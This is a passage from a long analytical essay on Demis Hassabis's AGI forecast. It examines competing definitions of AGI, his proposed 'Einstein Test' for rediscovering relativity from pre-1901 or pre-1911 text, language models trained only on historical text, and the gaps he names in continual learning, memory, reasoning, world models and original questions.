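Aguilera Briones used the loose standard in the top row to test a claim that current systems are already AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological profiles or efficient learning, and it was undecided under economic definitions because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so another researcher might score some of them differently. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result has since weakened his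 finding on efficient learning, though ARC Prize still writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

An AI's performance can depend heavily on whether one counts the software that gives it memory as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI has added something similar to its coding tool, where Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work once it fills its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

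Burnell and colleagues would probably give Astra credit for such aids, because they propose to test a system together with its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying human ability, and they are wary of tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a weakness. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Unless they accepted searchable notes as memory, Astra would lose up to ten points on their scale, however good it was at mathematics.

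Astra has come closer to meeting Hassabis's demand for invention than the word "fails" suggests. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI lowered it to 186. This is new mathematics, but people had posed the question long before, and Hassabis wants a system that also thinks of the questions. It is hard to tell from a single example whether that is a deep difference or only the next step.

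Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 97.6% in research mathematics, which is evidence that its abilities are uneven. But few people could get 57.2% on that exam, so the score is not evidence that the model falls short of the human mind. Only a comparison with people on the same tasks could show whether its weak spots are below human level.

### Whether anyone could check the forecast

If the same model can count as AGI under one definition but not another, a forecaster can make a prediction right or wrong by choosing the definition afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" because people tend to raise the standard whenever AI masters something that once seemed to need human intelligence. Siegler thinks the term has become a marketing term, and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it that way. Aguilera Briones is more concerned that whoever sets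 the definition has the power to decide when a company can announce AGI, which can affect share prices and regulation.

Hassabis and Brockman both have a stake in how AGI is defined. OpenAI benefits from a definition that its newest model meets, while Alphabet, which was behind in the summer of 2026, benefits from one that nobody has met yet. But Hassabis was already asking for consistency and original hypotheses in January 2025, twenty months before Astra, so he did not invent these conditions to reject a rival's claim to AGI.

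Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI makes his forecast bolder, since AI systems have to achieve more by October 2029. But the definition is also vague. It requires "all" human cognitive abilities, and a critic can always name another one that is missing. He has not said how consistent a system must be, or whose creativity it must match. If the models of 2029 are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, he could plausibly say either that AGI has arrived or that it needs a little longer.

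The natural reply is to set a test in advance, and DeepMind's own framework supplies much of what that would take. Hassabis could say, for instance, that AGI means beating the median adult on private tests of all ten faculties by October 2029, with an outside auditor. He would need to add a test of invention, which the framework lacks. The choice of threshold would also matter a great deal, because a system might pass the median years before it reached the 99th percentile.

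ARC Prize's experience suggests that even a fixed test would not fully settle whether AI had reached AGI. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would still need more moves than people to solve the games. Astra needed about half as many as people did. ARC Prize acknowledged the milestone but said that it did not amount to AGI, and began considering what its next benchmarks should measure. It had already said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not adopt this position in response to Astra's result.

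Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence alone will ever settle what AGI means, because people who define it differently also value different things. He is probably right, but people can check a forecast without universal agreement on the definition, as long as the forecaster says beforehand which result would count as a miss. The Einstein Test is the closest Hassabis has come to doing that.

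## The Einstein Test

The Einstein Test is Hassabis's proposal for telling whether an AI system has reached AGI. Researchers would train the system only on knowledge from before one of Albert Einstein's discoveries and see whether it made the discovery itself. Press reports of the October 2026 profile describe two versions. In Kanchwala's report, the system learns what people knew up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In InternetUA's report, the training data ends at 1901, and the system has to reproduce the papers Einstein published in 1905.

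### How the test developed

Hassabis has used both versions, and he described the idea long before the profile. In January 2025, when he asked Kantrowitz whether a system could have invented Go, he also asked whether one could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He gave no cutoff year or procedure. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) cite a TIME interview from the same year for what they call the "AGI Einstein test".

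The 1911 version dates from Hassabis's visit to India in February 2026. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature in Nature, reports that he proposed it at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* places it in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February. He may well have said it in both cities. By June he had switched to a 1901 cutoff, with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, as the target, in an interview published in Chinese as 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). 程 dates the 1901 version to February, probably by merging what he said in February and June.

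The reports also differ on how much the system would have to discover. In June Hassabis asked only for special relativity. InternetUA and 程 describe a test that covers the famous papers of 1905 together, and 程's list adds the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid) and E = mc². A system could discover one of these and miss the others, so anyone running the test would first have to ask Hassabis which version he meant.

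### Special relativity from the physics of 1901

Physicists in 1901 had two very successful theories that conflicted, according to *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the test from 虎嗅网. In Newton's mechanics, speeds add up, so someone chasing a beam of light at 60% of its speed should see it pull away at 40%. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a single speed, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and contain no term for the observer's motion. Einstein later recalled imagining himself chasing a light beam. If he caught up, he would see a motionless wave, which he thought was impossible both from experience and under Maxwell's equations (*Einstein World Models*, 2026).

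Most physicists thought that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound travels through air. If so, the Earth's motion through the ether should affect measurements of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect by splitting a beam, sending the two halves along perpendicular paths and recombining them. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes their apparatus, which sat on a stone slab floating in mercury and could detect tiny differences in travel time. They did not find the expected difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, just enough to hide the effect.

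In 1905 Einstein started from two postulates instead. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and light in empty space has the same speed, c, for all of them. A standard textbook derivation uses school algebra to get his main equations from these postulates. Suppose a train passes a platform at speed v. People on the platform measure distances x and times t, and passengers measure x′ and t′. Newton's rule is x′ = x − vt, with the same time for everyone. The derivation multiplies the right-hand side by an unknown correction factor, γ, which gives x′ = γ(x − vt). Neither observer is special, so the reverse rule must have the same form, x = γ(x′ + vt′).

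Let a flash of light go off as the two starting points pass each other. Everyone has to measure its speed as c, so x = ct and x′ = ct′. Substituting these gives ct′ = γ(c − v)t and ct = γ(c + v)t′. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling the times leaves c² = γ²(c² − v²), and therefore:

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.6 of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of the remaining 0.64 is 0.8, and γ is 1.25. While a clock on the train ticks off 10 seconds, 12.5 seconds pass on the platform, and a carriage that is 10 metres long to its passengers is 8 metres long to people on the platform. Solving for the passengers' time gives t′ = γ(t − vx/c²). This time depends on the position x, so two events that are simultaneous on the platform need not be simultaneous on the train. If two lamps 300,000 kilometres apart flash together as measured on the platform, the passengers find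 that the lamp further ahead flashed 0.75 seconds earlier.

The formulas for x′ and t′ are called the Lorentz transformation because Einstein was not the first to write them down. Lorentz had an approximate version in the 1890s, and Joseph Larmor published an equivalent set in a 1900 book, which a 1901 cutoff would include. Henri Poincaré asked in 1898 what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. The physicist Chad Orzel writes in *Relativity, Quantum, and the Internet* (2010) that Lorentz, FitzGerald and Poincaré were on the right track. A system that printed the Lorentz transformation might therefore only be repeating Larmor. To match Einstein, it would have to conclude that time differs between observers and that physics does not need the ether.

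Einstein's 1905 paper on light started from Max Planck's 1900 explanation of the glow of hot objects, which assumed that they exchange energy in packets proportional to the light's frequency. Einstein proposed that light itself comes in such packets, and used this to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. But Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brighter light frees more electrons without making them faster. A strict 1901 cutoff would exclude that result, so the system would have less evidence than Einstein did.

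### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Much of Einstein's work falls within the 1911 cutoff, including special relativity and his first steps towards a new theory of gravity. Galileo Unbound's *The Light in Einstein’s Elevator* quotes the 1907 article in which he assumed the "complete physical equivalence" of a gravitational field and an accelerating frame of reference. Someone in a closed lift cannot tell whether the floor presses on their feet because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating upwards. From this Einstein worked out in 1907 that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight, but got about half the correct figure because he did not yet know that space is curved.

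A system trained on those papers would start with the central physical idea. It would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations that link this curvature to matter and energy. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry, but Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to point him to it, and then spent years on equations that turned out to be wrong.

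The planet Mercury supplied a way to check the answer. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of them under Newton's theory. The remaining 43 arcseconds are a tiny discrepancy, which would take more than 8,000 years to add up to a single degree. Some astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet. In general relativity, each orbit turns the ellipse by an extra angle of

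6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43.

The 1915 version is easier to grade than the 1905 one because graders can check the answer against a number, 43 arcseconds per century. But a system could match that number by adjusting an existing law. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's orbit this way, changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. Graders should therefore ask for a theory that gives 43 without anything adjusted to fit.

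### Running the test, step by step

The testers would begin by collecting dated text, and not much of it exists. Luo and colleagues gathered about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library, some of them scientific, and only 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers. The collection is all in English, but Planck and Einstein published in German. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford used 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They estimated that they could eventually gather well over a trillion, which they expected to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1901 or 1911 would leave less text.

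The software that turns scans of old pages into text makes many mistakes, which worsens the shortage. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as well as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts, which would ruin the test.

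Text is in short supply partly because language models learn so inefficiently. Someone who read for eight hours a day for twenty years, at 300 words a minute, would read about a billion words. Einstein was 26 in 1905 and cannot have read much more than that, though he had also spent his life seeing and handling physical objects. For a system that learned as efficiently as he did, 54 billion tokens would be ample.

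Next, the testers would have to remove everything written after the cutoff. Sorting by date can miss some of it, since a library may file a 1960s volume of a journal under the year the journal began. Luo and colleagues found that their 1913 model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced both to such misdated volumes. Later editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books. The 1930 model that Levine and colleagues built had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

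Measured leakage is small. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events after their cutoffs, and no model described more than 0.9% of them correctly, even under the looser of two marking schemes. But under the stricter scheme, the best model recalled only about a third of the events before its cutoff, so the models may have been trained on some later material that they didn't recall. A larger model would probably recall more of it. The Einstein Test is also unusually sensitive to leaks, because a single page of a physics textbook could reveal the answer.

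Training a model to answer questions can also introduce modern influences. A model trained only on old books just continues text, so developers give it extra training, usually with help from a modern model. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge their model's answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the bullet-point style of today's chatbots. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this influence by building answers almost entirely from words in a historical source passage, but as a result their model follows instructions rather poorly.

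The testers then have to ask a question without hinting at the answer. "Explain why Michelson and Morley found nothing" directs the system to the right experiment, and "what if time is not absolute?" gives away the theory. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving the system observations from before relativity together with "consistency constraints", but the choice of constraints could easily become a hint. A fair test might also let the system request experiments that physicists of the time could have done, but then the testers would have to supply results without steering it.

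The physicists grading the system's answers would already know relativity, so they could easily read it into a vague sentence. One safeguard would be to mix the system's proposals with forgotten ones from real physicists of the period, hide from the graders who wrote which, and require equations that make definite predictions.

### What historical models have managed so far

Researchers have trained several language models only on old text, mostly to study history or how models learn. The model sizes in the table come from Luo and colleagues, except for GPT-1914's, which comes from *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). The science column shows scores on easy school-level multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25%. The last column shows the share of historical events before each model's cutoff that it could describe and date correctly.

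| Model | Period of text | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | School science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | – | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-1914 | 1880–1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion | – | – |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | – | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | – | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | – | – |
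| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern, for comparison) | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | – | 77.4% | – |

The most direct attempt at the Einstein Test is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. (GPT-1900 in the table appears to be the same project.) Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to 张, Hla described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect to the model and gave it the thought experiment about the lift. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light packets. It mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics without following how the phenomena were connected.

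Even the good answer may have repeated an old idea, because Newton thought that light consists of particles and many nineteenth-century books discuss his view. The lift was also a large hint, because Einstein did not think of it until after 1905.

However, we can learn very little about frontier models from this failure. GPT-1900 did only modestly better than guessing on the school science questions and no better than guessing on a harder set, where it scored 23.9%. Nobody would expect a person with those scores to discover relativity. The most capable model in the table, talkie, has a cutoff too late for either version of the test. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets for it, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a helicopter patent from 1935. In April 2026 they were training a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer.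 Even that model would be years behind the ones whose progress Hassabis is forecasting.

### Ways around the shortage of old text

Asking a strong modern model to reason as if it were 1901 would be a poor test of discovery, because the model was trained on thousands of accounts of relativity and cannot unlearn them on request. A lesser problem is that models imitate the past imperfectly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text did best when measured by the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models were far better at writing their own answers.

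Another approach is to disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms, to see whether a model can reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it. Relativity is particularly hard to disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of theories and asked which reinterpreted the existing physics and which patched it. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names showing, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when every name was replaced. Its accuracy on Einstein against Lorentz stayed at 100%, however, because it could recognize the formula for γ from the algebra alone.

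The safest way to keep a system from already knowing the answer is to test it on invented physics. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* both propose artificial worlds with hidden laws. Testers can then use the strongest available model, generate as many worlds as they like and know the right answer in advance. But the test loses the difficulty of the historical problem, because a designed world probably has a neat law to find, and a system that knows it is in a puzzle also knows that something is missing.

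Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind, which 张 describes. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from them, but when the researchers looked for the law it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each system. This was a special-purpose model of orbits, so a frontier model may not do the same. Still, the result shows why graders should want the theory written out, since a system can learn patterns in the data without finding the law behind them.

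### Whether a language model could pass at all

Some critics expect language models to fail the test however much old text they train on. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues this in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), using general relativity as his example. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which finds a rule in many cases, and abduction, which invents a new explanation. He accepts that a language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he says Einstein had too little data to find those assumptions by induction, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to such assumptions, and suggests letting AI try out ideas in realistic simulations of the physical world.

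His history is persuasive, but it doesn't justify the phrase "structurally incapable". Forty-three arcseconds a century is indeed a poor basis for inferring curved spacetime. But physicists also knew that Newton's gravity acts instantly, while special relativity forbids any influence faster than light. A model could notice that conflict in existing texts, without any new measurements. Mullainathan, who is also sceptical, thinks that AI made a "real conceptual advance" (in 张's Chinese account) when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, though by combining ideas already in the literature.

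虎嗅网 argues that in the 1901 version, a model would keep looking for answers that preserve absolute time because it takes its sense of what is reasonable from its training text. This underrates how much doubt was already in print. Ernst Mach had attacked Newton's absolute time in 1883, and Poincaré's essay on simultaneity appeared in 1898. The commentary is more convincing in arguing that a model might generate the right hypothesis among many others and fail to identify it as the one worth pursuing.

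### Objections to the test itself

Almost no human would pass the Einstein test. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein, and none of them produced special relativity as he did. The best reply to this objection is that a clean pass would be very strong evidence of original thinking, while a failure would not show that a system was less capable than an ordinary person. In the June interview Hassabis called the human brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible, which is a reason to take the brain's best work as the standard. But treating a pass as enough to call an AI "general" goes too far, since a system could derive relativity and still be unable to plan a holiday.

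The Einstein test also relies on a single discovery. Einstein may have been lucky, and so might a machine. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can rerun a model and repeat the test with other cutoffs and other discoveries. They would need to fix the rules first. The model should have to choose its own best answer, because if it makes a thousand attempts and a physicist who knows relativity picks the one that resembles the theory, the physicist has done part of the discovering.

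The objection I would expect physicists to press hardest is that the tester already knows which question matters.

Hassabis said in June that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and a test built around relativity gives the system the question. But the right question was less hidden in 1901 than this suggests. Lord Kelvin had given a lecture the year before on two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and a problem with the theory of heat. The first led to relativity and the second to quantum theory. The testers could also just ask what is wrong with current physics and let the system decide where to look.

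A stricter test would use a problem that nobody has solved. Hassabis suggested in June that a system able to pass the Einstein test could go on to propose extensions of string theory or new hypotheses about dark matter. Nobody knows the answers to such problems, so the answers can't leak and testers can't hint at them, but testers also have nothing to grade against. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that if AI succeeded on historical problems but failed on current ones, the remaining theories might be too complex or impossible to test.

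Checking a new theory can also take years, as Hassabis acknowledged. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight until 1919. If an AI system proposed an equally important theory in October 2029, at the end of Hassabis's range, physicists might not know until well into the 2030s whether it was right.

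## The abilities he says are still missing

Hassabis's list of what AI lacks changed much less than his timeline did. He says models do not learn after training, have crude memory, reason unreliably, plan badly over long periods, need a better grasp of the physical world, and do not come up with original ideas. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he named continual learning, consistency and new hypotheses as missing (The Singju Post, 2025). In April 2026 he told Y Combinator that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were "still unsolved" and that AGI would need all of them (*Demis Hassabis*). In that talk he put AGI at "like 2030 or something like this". No report of the October profile describes any of these problems as solved, and in InternetUA's account he still complains about inconsistent thinking and a lack of original ideas.

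### Learning after training

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a large model takes months, after which the developer fixes the weights and gives every user the same model. Anything new a user tells the model is added to the text it processes during that conversation, but the weights don't change. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, an interview from Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz compared this to having a "goldfish brain". Hassabis replied that he would ideally want a technique that "actually changes the model over time", and that nobody had worked out how to do this.

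Developers can of course go on training a finished model. The trouble is that old and new knowledge share the same weights, so a change that teaches the model one thing disturbs others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces one cause of it in detail. To predict the next token, a model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, which it computes from a vector wᵢ belonging to that token and a vector h representing the text so far. It then turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. At each training step, the program moves wᵢ a little way against the gradient

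(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

where yᵢ is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it did not. Suppose a developer trains an English-speaking model on Korean text. Most English tokens never come up, so their yᵢ is always 0, and every step pushes their scores down.

Adam, the usual training algorithm, amplifies these pushes even though pᵢ is tiny, because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A steady gradient of 0.0001 therefore produces about as large a step as a steady gradient of 1, and the unused tokens drift a long way. A one-line change to the algorithm removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the vectors after training recovered less than 5%.

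O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found forgetting that this fix could not have prevented. They taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained it on each fact in two fixed formats, it finished with only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts answered correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge, it answered 46% correctly. Drifting output vectors cannot have caused the forgetting, because these runs trained only small add-ons to the model's inner layers and did not change the output vectors.

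The same researchers then taught the model one fact followed by ten others. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. The model still answered 44% to 48% of the questions about it when they taught the later ten with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they used repetition. So a developer can't protect a piece of knowledge by teaching it well, and has to be careful with all later training. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. But it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the sentence stating that fact, so some of the lost knowledge may be recoverable.

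A good learner also has to discard outdated information. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same eight-billion-parameter model. One of them, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model teaches the next, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. But it was slow to replace outdated facts, presumably because the teacher model still contained them. Reinforcement learning was the best at updating facts, but errors in the reward signal easily disrupted it.

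Even a reliable method of continual learning would make it harder for companies to certify their models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing certification is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one fixed set of weights. If a model learned separately from each of a million customers, there would be a million versions to test.

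The gap has narrowed for small models in laboratory experiments, but none of these experiments used a frontier model. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes learning from feedback on a model's work in deployment, cites earlier research in which forgetting was worse in larger language models. The leading laboratories may have better methods that they have not published.

### Memory

Because the weights stay fixed, developers rely on the context window. Hassabis compares it to human working memory. People can hold about seven digits in working memory, while a model's window can hold a million tokens or more. He told Y Combinator that the industry was "using duct tape" by putting everything into the window, including things that are unimportant or wrong. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hassabis said that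 even with unlimited storage, the system would have to find the item that matters for the decision it is making.

He gave live video as an example. A million tokens cover only about twenty minutes of it, and he wants an assistant that understands what has happened in someone's life over a month or two. At that rate, a month of video at sixteen hours a day would take about 1.4 billion tokens, or 1,440 context windows of a million tokens each.

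His preferred model is the hippocampus, which he studied for his doctorate. During sleep, the brain replays important episodes from the day and works them into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay for its 2013 Atari program, which learned repeatedly from stored experiences. In the June 2026 interview that 新浪网 published, Hassabis said the key was to extract the useful information and integrate it without overwriting existing knowledge. On this view, memory and continual learning are largely the same problem, and a longer context window does not solve it.

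The published design closest to this is *Nested Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google. Its Hope model has a "continuum memory system", in which some parts of the network change often and others rarely. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) explains the idea using three kinds of memory: fast memory for the text in the context window, medium-term memory for patterns that last over a handful of interactions, and long-term memory for patterns that stay relevant much longer. It also describes a crude imitation built around existing models, with two stores of past prompts and answers. The system found a match for 47.7% of 310 test prompts. Reusing old answers saves computing, but it is very different from learning from them.

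For now, the workarounds for missing memory work fairly well. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, though they marked these answers more leniently than the ones behind the 46% figure. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the surrounding software preserved its hidden reasoning. These results suggest that the memory gap has narrowed a great deal within a single task, but there is much less evidence about memory that lasts for months.

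### Consistent reasoning and long-term plans

In September 2025 Hassabis called it "a nonsense" when competitors described their models as "PhD intelligences". He said the models had some PhD-level abilities but could still get high-school mathematics or simple counting wrong if someone phrased the question a certain way. In Versolexis's transcript of the April 2026 interview with 20VC, he called them "jagged intelligences" and said consistency might be one of the biggest remaining problems.

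Models' abilities are uneven partly because of how they learn. Training text covers some subjects and some ways of phrasing a question far better than others. Reinforcement learning then improves models most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem in its familiar form without learning the principle behind it.

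O'Neill and colleagues reproduced this unevenness on a small scale. After learning a fact by repetition, their model could often recite it without being able to use it. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, for example, it might only state that Zorvathine melts in the cold. Its score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted such recitations than when they required an answer to the question. Training on varied examples cut the difference to 3 or 4 points. So better training data can remove some unevenness without any new idea, at least for single facts in small models.

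Hassabis also wants models to check their own work. According to a summary of a Google DeepMind podcast, also titled *Demis Hassabis*, he said language models should use their thinking steps to review an answer before giving it. He pointed out that AlphaFold's predictions come with a measure of confidence, while language models' answers often do not.

Long-term planning is harder to judge. In the Davos interview, Hassabis gave the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. He said then that models could plan only over short periods. Astra's results show that models now handle unfamiliar games very well, but a game lasts hours at most. If AGI is due by October 2029, nobody will have time to watch a system carry out a ten-year plan, so any evidence will have to come from shorter projects or simulations.

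### Understanding the physical world

Text leaves out a lot that everyone knows from experience, such as how a cloth folds or how far a spilled drink spreads. Hassabis has argued that a system cannot learn spatial dynamics and intuitive physics from text alone. To address this, Google DeepMind is building world models, systems that predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

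A video-based world model can learn by prediction. It receives the frames so far, and perhaps an action such as "turn left", and generates the next frame. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the generated frame and the actual one. The model picks up regularities such as gravity and reflections, without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions.

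Genie 3, which the laboratory released in 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore with the arrow keys. Hassabis said at the All-In Summit that it had learned from many millions of videos and some synthetic data from game engines. In one demonstration, a character paints marks on a wall, looks away and looks back, and the marks are still there. The model doesn't store the wall as a 3D object, so it has to generate the same marks again. Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for "a minute or two".

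A robot with a world model could predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was testing models that would give its vehicles a kind of "imagination" for unpredictable or dangerous situations. In June Hassabis predicted that in two to three years AI could generate a full virtual world like the one in his 2003 game *Republic: The Revolution*.

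Generated video has quickly come to look more realistic, but it is less clear whether the models understand physics. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that generated video was accurate enough to satisfy the human eye but not completely accurate as physics, and in June he said his laboratory was building tests with marble runs, falling objects and gravity. Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it learned from them without finding Newton's law, which is a good reason for caution. Until Google DeepMind publishes results from its physics tests, outsiders can say only that this gap has narrowed by an unknown amount.

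### Whether code and text could be enough

Some researchers expect a shortcut to AGI through models that write software and improve themselves. At the Cannes Lions festival in June 2026, the journalist Reed Albergotti asked Hassabis whether text-based models of this kind, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could lead to AGI, or whether it still required a multimodal approach, which combines text with images, video and sound. Hassabis answered that a "full AGI system" would also need to understand the physical world, according to the transcript in Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). Albergotti replied that he would take that as a no. A Chinese report, AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), presented his answer as a flat statement that self-improvement through code and text alone cannot achieve AGI. Hassabis's view is probably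 close to that, but he didn't put it so strongly.

The argument's premises are that AGI must understand the physical world and that code and text cannot teach this. Even if both are true, they rule out less than the Chinese summary suggests. A self-improving text model that became good enough at AI research could design and train a video model, then connect the two. The resulting AGI would understand the physical world, even though it was developed from a model trained on code and text.

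The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because Hassabis has underestimated how much models can learn from text before and may be doing so again. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, he said that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers learned language from the internet without acting in the world. He suggested that language contains more information about the world than linguists had thought, and that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience.

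A better argument for his position is that robots can't run experiments as quickly as software can. Stellar Moments reports that on the Davos panel he could see AI improving AI in coding and mathematics, but thought that including robots would introduce physical constraints.

His position also suits Google, which has invested heavily in video and world models. He told Kantrowitz that Anthropic did not make such models and concentrated on coding and language. But DeepMind was training agents on the raw pixels of Atari games long before it had a rival in language models, so he did not adopt this view to defend a product.

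### Asking new questions

Hassabis distinguishes between solving a problem and thinking of one worth solving, which is why he proposed the Einstein Test. At Davos he said that coming up with a "breakthrough conjecture" was much harder than proving one, and that today's systems were nowhere near producing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, no matter how many Erdős problems they solved.

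Training gives models little practice at coming up with new questions. They learn to predict text that people have written, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for answers that someone can check. A new question has no known answer to check against, and its value may not be apparent for years. Hassabis suspects that great scientists often find their questions by analogy with a pattern from another field, and he thinks models lack some of the reasoning this requires.

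Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, connects this gap with the previous one. Hassabis told him that "imagination is a type of simulation", and Einstein did picture himself moving alongside light. If invention depends on picturing physical situations, better world models should help. That is plausible for relativity but much less so for pure mathematics, where AI has made the most progress, including Astra's new result on the gaps between primes.

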